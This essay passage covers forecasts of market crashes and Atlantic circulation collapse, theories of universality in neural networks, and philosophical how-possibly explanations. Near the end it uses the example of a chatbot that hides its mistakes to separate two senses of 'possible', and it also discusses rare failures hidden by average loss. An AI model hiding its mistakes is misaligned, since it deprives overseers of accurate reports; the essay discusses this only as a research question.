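*Critical Crashes*, a paper by proponents of the model, examines how early the model could have identified the crashes of 1929 and 1987. For 1987, data from a year or more beforehand gave no conclusive result. For 1929, the fit settled on the right date only about four months ahead. Four months' notice would be valuable if reliable, but fits to known crashes can't show how often the method would have given a false alarm.

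*On the nature of the stock market* describes a trial that made a new fit every weekday for 63 days and produced 30 predictions of a crash. A statistical comparison of market returns did not settle whether the predictions carried any information. The main problem was that the seven-parameter fit often reached a poor solution with the wrong tc. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010), a study of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, adds that the swings taken as signs of a coming crash sometimes precede a smooth decline or even a further rise.

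Few people published forecasts before the event. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, critics of the method disclosed that it had produced one success and one failure, and complained that its proponents had reported only the success. The failure was a predicted crash in Japanese government bonds in August 1995 (the critics first wrote May, then corrected it in *Reply to Johansen's comment*). Johansen argued that the bonds did fall a long way, but smoothly. The critics answered that the formula describes the approach to a sudden break, so a smooth decline would be odd evidence for it. They also pointed out that some crashes happen before tc.

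The model allows for a crash at tc, an earlier crash (because the hazard rate is already high before tc), or a bubble that ends without a crash. Because all three outcomes fit the model, a handful of forecasts can't tell us much about whether it is right. The proponents' fullest defence, *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, covers 20 major cases and includes tests on 20 years of Hong Kong data that they had not used to build the model. Even so, they concluded that the problem was "still in its infancy".

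Sornette later adopted a much better test. In late 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues identified four bubbles in sealed documents for *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009). They immediately published a digital fingerprint of each document and revealed the contents the following May, so nobody could alter a forecast or quietly drop one. The hypothesis they were testing, as stated in a later volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), is that forecasts can bracket the end of a bubble "with a reliability better than chance". Four forecasts are too few to establish this, because someone who tossed a coin for each would get all four right one time in 16.

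### Crashes without a common exponent

If crashes were critical points of one kind, they should share the same exponent β, as Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette acknowledged. Their values of β for the crashes of 1987 and 1997 differ by less than 5 per cent, but the value for 1929 is substantially different. Jhun and colleagues also cite a study of 88 years of the Dow Jones index that found no characteristic value of β. They conclude that crashes do not form a universality class in the strict sense. Sornette replied that crashes are transitions in systems far from equilibrium, where universality is generally weaker.

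Jhun and colleagues nevertheless think the model offers a causal explanation of crashes. Log-periodic swings typically arise in networks that look the same at certain magnifications, such as a hierarchy in which some traders influence many others. In such a network, a small disturbance can spread through the whole market, so a crash needs no external trigger. The explanation is causal, in their view, because changing the network would change the chance of a crash. A regulator could in principle use it to prevent a crash or stop one from spreading.

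Other critics reject the approach altogether. The economists Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller argue that human behaviour is much less stable than physical phenomena. Ilinski objects that speculators act within minutes and fund managers over years, so imitation could hardly spread to all of them at once. The critics who disclosed the failed bond forecast saw no convincing theory behind the idea that crashes are critical points.

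The proposal for regulators has a clear advantage over the forecasts because a regulator who believes that imitation makes markets fragile can act without knowing when a crash will come. But the evidence that imitation in a hierarchical network causes crashes comes largely from the same fits that performed poorly as forecasts. Sornette has since suggested that the basic sign of a coming crash is positive feedback and that the swings may be secondary, which is a more modest and probably safer claim.

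### The Atlantic circulation as a saddle-node

Climate scientists started with firmer mathematics. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water into the North Atlantic. *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* explains that the water cools there, becomes dense and sinks. The flow partly sustains itself, because the salt it brings makes the water denser. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salt, which could weaken the flow and further reduce the salt it brings. *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* traces the idea of a threshold to the oceanographer Henry Stommel, who found two stable states in a model with only two boxes of water.

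A stable state can disappear through a saddle-node bifurcation, in which it meets an unstable state and both vanish. Close to that point, every system that undergoes this bifurcation follows the same simple equation, called the normal form. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used it with added noise:

dX = −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB.

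X is the strength of the circulation, A and m set the scales, and σ dB is a random push. The control parameter λ starts negative and rises towards zero. While λ is negative, the model has a stable state at m + √(|λ|/A) and an unstable one at m − √(|λ|/A). At λ = 0 the two merge, and the circulation collapses. A large enough random push can also carry X past the unstable state before λ reaches 0.

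After a small push, X returns to the stable state at a rate r = 2√(A|λ|). As λ approaches zero, r falls and the system takes longer to recover, which is called critical slowing down. As a result, the variance of X, σ²/2r, grows, and successive measurements become more alike. When λ has covered three quarters of the distance to zero, r has halved and the variance has doubled.

Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a "fingerprint" that goes back to 1870, the sea surface temperature in part of the North Atlantic minus twice the global average. Its variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements) have exceeded their earlier levels since about 1970. To estimate a tipping date, they assumed that λ has risen linearly since 1924 and will continue to do so. The square of r then falls linearly and reaches zero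 in 2057. A second method, which fits the equation directly, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

In a rough version of the first method, the predicted collapse date depends heavily on how much the variance has risen. The last 50-year window of data is centred on 1995, 71 years after the assumed start. If the variance had risen by 46 per cent by then, the predicted date would be 2057. A rise of 20 per cent would give 2156, and a rise of 10 per cent would give 2333.

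Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had evidence for their equation from climate models driven slowly to collapse. The strength of the circulation in these models followed the predicted square-root curve surprisingly well, even far from the threshold. They noted that the threshold differed considerably between models, as one would expect of a non-universal quantity. They hoped to find the real ocean's threshold from observations.

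### How far the date moves

The dates had already shifted before outside critics responded. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint gave 2034 to 2128, and the published article gave 2025 to 2095, later corrected to 2037 to 2109. Other researchers produced much larger shifts by changing the assumptions.

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to artificial data from a system that cannot tip. The method still predicted a tipping date every time. A simpler method, which extrapolates the autocorrelation, correctly predicted no tipping in only about a quarter of the runs.

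They also used different data. The temperature record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used is sparse in its early decades, and the procedure for filling its gaps pulls missing values towards the average. This makes the early variance too small, so part of the later increase is an artefact. Other records, with gaps filled differently, give very different dates.

Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, then changed the equation. The quadratic normal form has a tipping point for any parameter values, so fitting it can only estimate when tipping will occur, not whether it will. They used a cubic equation, which allows either an abrupt collapse or a smooth, reversible decline. It fitted the same data at least as well, and its best fit had no collapse. When they generated artificial data from that fit, the original method again predicted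 a collapse around the middle of this century.

| Analysis | Date of collapse (95 per cent range) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as corrected | 2065 (2037–2109) | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Global average subtracted once, not twice | 2123 (2075–2288) | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Bayesian fit with weaker assumptions about A | 2122 (2055–2512) | Morr and colleagues |
| No penalty on small values of A | 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with revised code | Morr and colleagues |
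| Another temperature record | in the 3000s | Ben-Yami and colleagues |
| Another record and another fingerprint | after 4700 | Ben-Yami and colleagues |
| Cubic equation | no collapse | Morr and colleagues |

The confidence interval was too narrow even if the quadratic equation is correct. Morr and colleagues simulated that equation with a true collapse date of 2174. In about 15 per cent of runs, the whole interval ended by 2109, missing the true date. A valid 95 per cent interval should miss at most 5 per cent of the time. The problem seems to shrink if the true values are close to those Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated, but nobody knows whether they are.

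The two critical studies share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. The test on a system that cannot tip is still hard to rebut, because it doesn't depend on how the real ocean behaves. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen said that their result assumed an approximately correct model and that the true uncertainty was larger. But they also wrote that they predicted a collapse "with high confidence", and the method can't support that confidence.

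### Other ways to collapse

A better temperature record would not remove all of these difficulties. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that some simple models of the AMOC lose stability through a different kind of bifurcation, the subcritical Hopf. In those models the recovery rate falls in a straight line, whereas the rough calculation assumed that its square does. If the variance still varies inversely with the rate, the 46 per cent rise in variance puts the tipping point at 2148 instead of 2057. An analyst who correctly concluded that the circulation was losing stability could therefore misdate the tipping point by about 90 years by assuming the wrong kind of bifurcation.

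The circulation might also shut down only in part, or in several steps. And it may not have time to adjust to the present rate of warming, in which case critical slowing down may become detectable only long after λ has passed its critical value. Lohmann describes a "catch-22" for people who rely on these signals. Researchers like them because they are generic and need no realistic model of the ocean, but for the same reason, researchers can't tell from them whether a major or a minor change is coming without such a model.

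Tests on simulated and ancient climates have given mixed results. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports an excellent prediction, from older sediment data, of the end of "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago. But the researchers already knew that this transition had happened, so the case can't show how often the method gives false alarms. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* found the signals from a simulated collapse promising enough to recommend using new monitoring arrays to look for them. However, *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, which used a different climate model, found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation in various 300-year periods before the collapse.

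Researchers still disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) has weakened. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach opposing conclusions, as their titles indicate. The disagreement matters for the saddle-node forecast because its recovery rate is proportional to X − m. In that equation, a circulation that has not weakened has not lost stability either, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

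### Why the form does not give the date

In both fields the theory supplied the shape of a curve, and the researchers had to get the date by fitting that curve to data. Like a critical temperature, the date varies from system to system. It depends on how far the system is from its threshold and how fast it is approaching, and neither the power law nor the normal form contains this information.

Another problem is that a forecast is most useful long before the tipping point, when the model has the least support. The normal form is exact only very close to the bifurcation, and the power law for crashes is supposed to hold near tc. For example, the crash model's fit for 1929 settled on a date only when the crash was a few months away.

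Forecasters can learn more from their mistakes about market crashes than from their mistakes about ocean circulation. Markets crash repeatedly, so Sornette and colleagues could seal their forecasts and wait to see whether they came true. Lohmann calls predicting the collapse of a climate system under human influence a "zero-shot" problem, because nobody has observed such a collapse to check the method against, and concludes that a forecast of this kind first needs a very strong theoretical basis. The ocean forecast has a better basis than the crash forecast, since a theorem supports the normal form near a bifurcation, whereas the hazard rate's power law was a guess. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the ocean is near a bifurcation.

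Both models contributed something besides dates. The crash model showed how a market could collapse without bad news and gave regulators a possible cause to investigate. Oceanographers learned from the saddle-node model what to measure. Ben-Yami and colleagues accept that critical slowing down in the AMOC fingerprints remains statistically significant after allowing for errors in the data. They take this as evidence that the circulation has become less stable, a claim about the past that needs far fewer assumptions than predicting a date.

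Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist at Potsdam University, said of the 2023 forecast that the position of the tipping point was still very uncertain, but that several methods suggested it was closer than scientists had thought. He added that we would want to rule out this risk with 99.9 per cent certainty. A government can cut emissions on those grounds without knowing the decade of the collapse. But deciding when to finish adapting ports and farms requires an estimate of the decade, which Morr and colleagues advise against giving.

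## Do neural networks share universal behaviour?

Every minimal model of a neural network rests on the assumption that the details it leaves out do not affect the behaviour in question. Researchers can test this assumption by training thousands of networks and changing one detail at a time. It holds for some details and some behaviours, and mathematicians have proved it in a few cases. But most of the proofs concern networks before training, or averages over many inputs, and safety decisions often depend on other properties of networks.

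### Why wide networks forget their initial weights

A network computes in layers of units called neurons, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Before training, the weights are random, and an engineer has to choose the distribution to draw them from.

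The choice of weight distribution hardly matters in a wide network. If a neuron has n inputs, each equal to 1, and its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n, the sum S of the weights has variance 1 whatever their distribution. The average of S⁴ depends on the shape of the distribution of S, and is 3 for a bell curve (a Gaussian). If each weight is +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, the average is 3 − 2/n, which is 1 for a single input and 2.98 for 100. If the weights are spread evenly over an interval, it is 3 − 1.2/n, which is 1.8 for a single input and 2.988 for 100. Both averages approach 3 as n grows. By the central limit theorem, the whole distribution of S approaches a Gaussian, because S adds up many independent contributions and none of them dominates.

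This argument works much like the renormalization of a chain of spins. Adding two independent copies of S and dividing by √2 is equivalent to doubling the width. This step keeps the variance at 1 and halves the gap between the average of S⁴ and 3, so repeating it drives the gap to zero. The bell curve is the fixed point, and the shape of the original distribution is irrelevant in the physicist's technical sense.

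Radford Neal established the result in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. Deeper networks are harder because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same neurons in the layer before, so their values are not independent. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved that the dependence is weak enough not to matter:

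1. Once the values in one layer are known, each neuron in the next layer computes a sum of independent terms, which is nearly Gaussian if the layer is wide.
2. The variance of that sum depends on the earlier layer only through an average over all its neurons.
3. In a wide layer this average hardly varies from one random draw to another, so its expected value can take its place.

As the widths grow, the outputs for any set of inputs therefore follow a joint bell curve, and one can calculate its variances and covariances layer by layer. Other mathematicians have relaxed the conditions. *Beyond IID weights* (2023) covers weights that are mostly zero or depend on one another in certain ways, and *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

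Hanin also shows which details do matter. The first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose there is a single input equal to 1 and the neurons apply the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output of an infinitely wide network has a variance of 0.58 if the first-layer weights are +1 or −1, but 0.39 if they come from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. The constants that neurons add to their sums, called biases, must also be Gaussian. The weights must not take extreme values too often, or a few neurons can dominate at any width. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) derives limits for networks with such weights, and these limits can contain random terms that the ordinary Gaussian limit lacks.

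This universality is proved and its limits are known, so it fully meets Batterman's standard. But it applies only to untrained networks. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so the theorem's conditions no longer hold. In some trained language models, removing a single weight can ruin the output, which could not happen if every contribution were negligible.

### The neural tangent kernel

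To follow a wide network through training, one has to know how far its weights move. A toy network with n neurons and no nonlinear steps is enough to show this. Each neuron has an incoming weight b and an outgoing weight a, and the output for input x is

f(x) = m · x · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ),

where m is a fixed multiplier. Every weight starts at +1 or −1. In half the neurons the two weights have the same sign and in the other half they have opposite signs, so the output starts at 0. Suppose the target is an output of 1 for an input of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. One training step with learning rate η adds ηmb to each a and ηma to each b, which raises the output to 2ηm²n.

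By the central limit theorem, setting m to 1/√n keeps the output of a random network at a steady size as the width n grows. The output after one step is then 2η, so a learning rate of 0.5 reaches the target at any width. Each weight moves by 0.5/√n, which is 5 per cent of its size at width 100 and 0.5 per cent at width 10,000. As the width goes to infinity, the change in each weight shrinks to zero, but together the changes still move the output all the way to the target.

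When the weights barely move, the output is almost a linear function of them. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (2019) develops this result for networks with any number of layers. A single function then determines the course of training, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes when each parameter changes a little. K therefore measures how much a training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. K generally changes as the network learns, but in the limit of infinite width, with the 1/√n scaling and small steps, it stays fixed. For squared error, theorists can then write down the final network exactly.

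A wide network in this limit is therefore linearized and learns no features, a regime theorists call "lazy". This regime describes part of how real networks behave. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that theorems about idealized limits rarely yield predictions that an experiment on a real model could refute, but treats the neural tangent kernel as an exception. Early in training, real image classifiers closely match their linearized versions. The agreement improves with width and fades as the features start to change.

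Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) is nearly linear. Developers use fine-tuning to change how a chatbot behaves, so this could be useful for safety. But the linear description starts from features the model learned earlier, which the infinite-width kernel can't supply.

### Carrying settings from a small network to a large one

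The alternative is to set m to 1/n and compensate by multiplying the learning rate by n, so that η = η₀n. The output after one step is 2η₀, which again hits the target when η₀ is 0.5. But each weight moves by half its size, however wide the network is. In neurons whose two weights have the same sign, both grow from 1 to 1.5 in size, and in the others both shrink to 0.5. Some neurons now matter more than others, which is about the simplest form of feature learning.

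The table compares these two scalings with a conventional one, which has no multiplier and starts the outgoing weights at +1/√n or −1/√n. The target output is 1 throughout.

| Scaling | Output after one step, width 100 | Output after one step, width 10,000 | Change in incoming weights, width 100 | Change in incoming weights, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, η = 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
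| Neural tangent, η = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Maximal update, η₀ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A learning rate of 0.01 works well for the conventional network at width 100 but is a hundred times too large at width 10,000. The maximal update parametrization (μP) avoids this problem in real networks. It writes each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ · width^c for the learning rate, and chooses the powers so that every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. A value of η₀ tuned on a small network can then be reused on a large one.

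Greg Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022. They tuned the settings on a network with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large network beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training run.

This is probably the best case so far of theory guiding a costly decision about a large language model through experiments on a small one, but the conditions were favourable. The small network had the same design as the large one and similar data, so the two differed mainly in size. The engineers measured η₀ on the small network rather than deriving it from theory, much as physicists have to measure a critical temperature. They could also see from the loss whether the transfer had worked. Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully explain the success, because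 it describes infinitely wide networks, whereas transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as real networks get wider. Several groups have found evidence that a few statistics, which settle early as width increases, approximately determine those settings.

The same analysis shows that some details do matter. Every way of scaling a network with width that keeps training from stalling or exploding leads to one of two limits, lazy or feature-learning. The two resemble universality classes, and changing one number can move a network between them. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 neurons was trained to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. A toy model with the wrong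 multiplier would therefore misrepresent how the real network learns, and researchers could not detect the mistake from the loss alone.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

The experiments on representations compare networks that differ in much more than width. A network's representation of an input is the list of values its neurons take when it processes that input. Networks with different starting weights end up with different parameters, but their representations are often alike. Simon and colleagues report similar representations in networks with different designs and training objectives, and in networks trained on different photograph collections, ImageNet and Places-365. Researchers have also found that language models' representations grow more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve. Outputs are sometimes similar too, as when image generators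 with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

How similar two networks look depends on the measure. Suppose one network has two neurons and represents three inputs as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a second represents them as the same points rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between the inputs are unchanged, so the networks are identical by a measure based on distances. They differ when compared neuron by neuron, because no neuron in the second network behaves like any neuron in the first. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure. They list two open problems: which measure is right, and which networks converge.

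The most likely reason for the convergence is that the networks learn from similar data. Word frequencies follow the same power law in many languages, and many kinds of images and sounds share statistical patterns. If this explanation is right, similar representations are evidence that a network's data matters more than one might think, and its design less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured both effects directly at a small scale by combining the standard training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. Most toy models simplify both the network and the data, but these results suggest that a model that simplifies only the network may be safer to rely on than one that simplifies only the data.

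### Scaling laws and their exponents

Loss is the quantity for which networks look most like physical systems. Within one family of designs, it falls as a power law when computing power, data or network size grows:

L = C · X^(−a),

where X is one of these resources and C and a are constants. The form recurs in many settings, but the exponent does not. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the resources lower the loss by 11 per cent, and with 0.1 they lower it by 21 per cent. In fluids and magnets, the exponent is exactly what the members of a universality class share. For networks, Simon and colleagues write that the exponents seem to depend mainly on structure in the data and may also depend on the design and the training algorithm. No theory can yet predict them reliably in realistic settings.

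Some details also become more important with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements to training help little in small runs, or even do harm, but help more as runs grow. In Davidson's invented example, a design change makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A physicist would call such a change relevant, because its effect grows with scale. Someone who studied only small networks might reasonably leave it out and then be wrong about large ones.

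Recent data from OpenAI show how abruptly a steady trend can change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line by nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, but the second line gives 0.117.

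This doesn't refute scaling laws, which relate loss to resources for a given method, not to time. But it shows that more than three years of regular behaviour can end when developers change what they do. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to enlarge its training runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The measurement might also account for part of the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small, but considers an artefact unlikely.

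### Renormalizing a network

Each of these results concerns one detail or one quantity. A renormalization group for networks would give a general way to sort details into relevant and irrelevant ones, and several groups of physicists have tried to build one. The first obstacle is that a network has no obvious small scale like the distance between neighbours in a chain of spins. Some early attempts treated each layer of a network as one step of averaging. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that this work had not produced a formula for how well a network does on new data.

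Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, went further. They start from an infinitely wide lazy network, whose kernel divides what it can learn into patterns. Pattern number k has a strength λₖ, and strong patterns come first. After training on P examples, the network reproduces a fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of each pattern in the target, where κ is the amount of noise in training. In many real datasets the strengths follow a power law, λₖ ∝ k^(−1−α). Suppose that λₖ is 1/k² and κ is 1. With 100 examples, the network learns 99 per cent of the first pattern, half of the tenth and 1 per cent of the hundredth. With 10,000 examples, it learns 99 per cent of the tenth and half of the hundredth.

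The weak patterns take the place of small-scale detail. Each renormalization step removes the weakest of them and rescales the rest. Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a small departure from the lazy limit, representing either a finite width or a change in the loss function. They find that its influence fades when there is enough data, and the network's error falls in the same way as in the Gaussian limit.

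Physicists have shown in at least one case that details of a network do not affect a behaviour, in this case how average error falls with more data. The proof covers networks close to the lazy limit that learn from data with a power-law spectrum, and it fails if too much of the target lies in the weak patterns. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model that learns features freely, or for any behaviour as specific as giving harmful advice.

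The theory also suggests why scaling exponents vary. If the target's squared content in pattern k falls as k^(−1−β), then in the lazy limit the error shrinks roughly as P^(−β/(1+α)). With α = 1, a hundred times more data cuts the error by 90 per cent if β = 1, but by only 37 per cent if β = 0.2. α and β determine the exponent here, as dimension and symmetry do for magnets, and they come largely from the data. Anyone applying a toy model's exponent to a real network should therefore first check that the two have similar spectra.

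### Typical cases and rare ones

Simon and colleagues say the theory they hope for will describe coarse statistics and favour accurate predictions of the average case over strict bounds on the worst case. This is sensible, since they find the most regular behaviour in averages over many weights and inputs. However, a safety decision may depend on what a system does once in a million conversations.

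Even the central limit theorem is much less accurate for extreme outcomes than for typical ones. The chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses of a coin is 2.84 per cent, and the bell curve gives 2.87. For at least 90 heads, the bell curve gives a probability about 90 times too high. For other distributions, it can be far too low. How fast the extremes approach the bell curve depends on the same details that drop out of the typical case. A proof that those details are irrelevant on average therefore doesn't justify ignoring them when looking for rare failures.

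The average loss can hide such failures. If a network's loss is 10 instead of the usual 2 on one input in 100,000, its average loss rises by only 0.00008. OpenAI's loss fell by that much in less than two days even before the acceleration. But a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 1,000 failures a day.

Renormalization makes this worse. A pattern that occurs in only one input in a million has a strength of at most about a millionth of the kernel's largest value, so it is among the first that the procedure removes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues can remove it because it contributes almost nothing to the average error, but it might be the only pattern of interest to someone looking for a dangerous response to an unusual request.

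Coarse averages can still inform some safety decisions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their systems. An average suits this decision because it depends on how capable models are in general. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after its first stage of training. But Kaplan adds that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to be helpful and harmless, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which a limit on loss alone would have treated as equals because they had roughly the same loss,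 although their capability scores were 127 and 149.

### Answers to sceptics

One objection to Simon and colleagues' programme is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades. These are reasons for patience, but someone who has to make a decision this year can't use a theory that may arrive later.

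They have a stronger answer to the objection that theorists understand only networks that are far too primitive. They concede that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of single components are already useful. The transfer of learning rates supports this argument. It also shows that a trustworthy local theory needs a narrow question and an experiment that can answer it.

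Another objection is that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and training steps doesn't describe. Simon and colleagues reply that networks can be studied at the level of physics, biology or psychology. They place their own theory at the physics level, furthest from psychology, which includes a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They hope that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of trained networks will connect the two levels. This is a large concession for safety, because most of the decisions at issue are about behaviour at the psychological level. They also accept that a theory of data will be necessary, and regard it as part of the same project.

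Some people ask why humans should develop a theory at all if AI will soon understand itself. Simon and colleagues answered in April 2026 that AI alone was unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that overseeing AI requires a theory people can read. Their forecast already looks less secure, since Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a possible burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing. But their argument about oversight doesn't depend on who discovers the theory.

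They also expect their theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", as every physical science does outside some regime. They accept this limitation in exchange for a simple picture of large, ordinary networks. The limitation is awkward for anyone who reasons from toy models, since a toy model is itself small and handcrafted. Evidence that large networks resemble one another doesn't show that a network with two neurons, or a single attention head, resembles them too.

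## How-possibly explanations and what they establish

A toy model may provide a how-possibly explanation even when nobody can show that it shares a universality class with its target, and sometimes that is all an argument needs. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what such an explanation does and doesn't establish.

### Two senses of "possible"

The philosopher William Dray introduced the term "how-possibly explanation" in the 1950s. In one of his examples, a baseball fielder catches a ball 20 feet above the ground, and people who only hear about the catch can't see how that was possible. The fielder had climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. Knowing about the ladder removes the reason for thinking the catch was impossible, but it doesn't explain why the catch had to happen.

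The ladder in Dray's example was real, but later philosophers also use "how-possibly explanation" for explanations that may turn out to be false. They contrast these with how-actually explanations, which describe how something actually came about. *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) adds that a model is evidence for a claim that something is, or could be, the explanation, rather than an explanation of either kind itself.

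Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, writes a how-actually explanation as "p because q". It is true only if p and q are both facts and p happened because of q. A how-possibly explanation has the form

◇(p because q),

where ◇ means "it is possible that". This can also be true or false, so a modeller who offers one has made a claim that needs support.

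"Possible" has two senses here. Something is epistemically possible if what we know doesn't rule it out, and objectively possible if the world allows it, whatever anyone knows. It was objectively possible for Abraham Lincoln to die of pneumonia, but it isn't epistemically possible that he did, because we know he was shot. Conversely, for someone who hasn't checked, it may be epistemically possible that 1,003 is prime, but it isn't objectively possible, because 1,003 equals 17 × 59.

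People who argue about AI safety easily confuse two senses of "possible". "For all we know, this chatbot hides its mistakes" means that we haven't ruled it out, and nobody needs a model to establish that. "Training of this kind can produce a chatbot that hides its mistakes" is a claim about training, and a toy model might be evidence for it.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Philosophers' favourite example is Schelling's model of segregation, described earlier. In the version used here, an agent moves if fewer than one-third of its neighbours share its colour, so an agent with eight neighbours stays only if at least three share its colour.

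Start with the most thoroughly mixed city there could be, with dark (D) and light (L) agents alternating like the squares of a chessboard. Everyone is content. An agent in the middle has four like neighbours out of eight, an agent on the edge has two out of five, and an agent in a corner has one out of three. Now suppose that the dark agent diagonally next to one corner moves away for an unrelated reason, such as a new job, and a light agent takes its place. This is what happens to that corner of the city, with dots for empty squares:

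```
Before        After
D L D L       . L . L
L D L D       L L L D
D L D L       . L D L
L D L D       L D L D
```

The dark agent in the corner now has no dark neighbours, and the nearest dark agents along the two edges each have only one out of five. All three move to other empty squares. No other dark agent will take their places, because it would have the same neighbours, but any light agent would. Two of the light agents, which used to have dark neighbours on three sides, now have none. One move that had nothing to do with colour led to all of this, even though everyone in the city would accept being outnumbered two to one.

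This particular chain stops after three departures. In Schelling's simulation, though, the agents start at random, and many are discontented from the beginning. With equal numbers of each colour, about one in seven agents with eight neighbours has at most two of its own colour next to it. When a discontented agent moves, others can become discontented too, and so the colours separate. They can end up far more separated than any agent wanted. Hayes (2013) describes a version in which families would be happy with an even mix but end up in enclaves where about 80 per cent of their neighbours are of the same race.

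The model refutes the claim that segregation requires people to want it, since a single possible case of segregation without that desire is enough to disprove the claim.

Schelling's model doesn't explain why Chicago is segregated. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, begins by listing other sources of segregation, including organizational practices and correlation with another nonrandom variable. Income is an obvious candidate. The philosopher Mäki points out that the checkerboard also excludes forceful zoning, large price differences and collective action. Surveys of American cities have found that many people want their own group to be the majority nearby, and some researchers blame housing discrimination. *The Schelling Model*, a notebook page first written in 2012, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how segregation in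 America arose.

Schelling also warned that one usually can't infer individual motives from aggregate patterns. Neither a map of a segregated city nor Schelling's model proves whether the city's residents wanted segregation.

### Credible worlds and impossible stories

All this assumes that the checkerboard shows something about what can happen in cities, not just on checkerboards. *Credible worlds* (Sugden 2001) gives an influential reason to think so. In Sugden's view, the checkerboard is an imaginary city that Schelling constructed, not a simplified Chicago. We can draw conclusions about real cities from it only by inductive inference, and we can be more confident in that inference if the model is a credible account of what could have been true.

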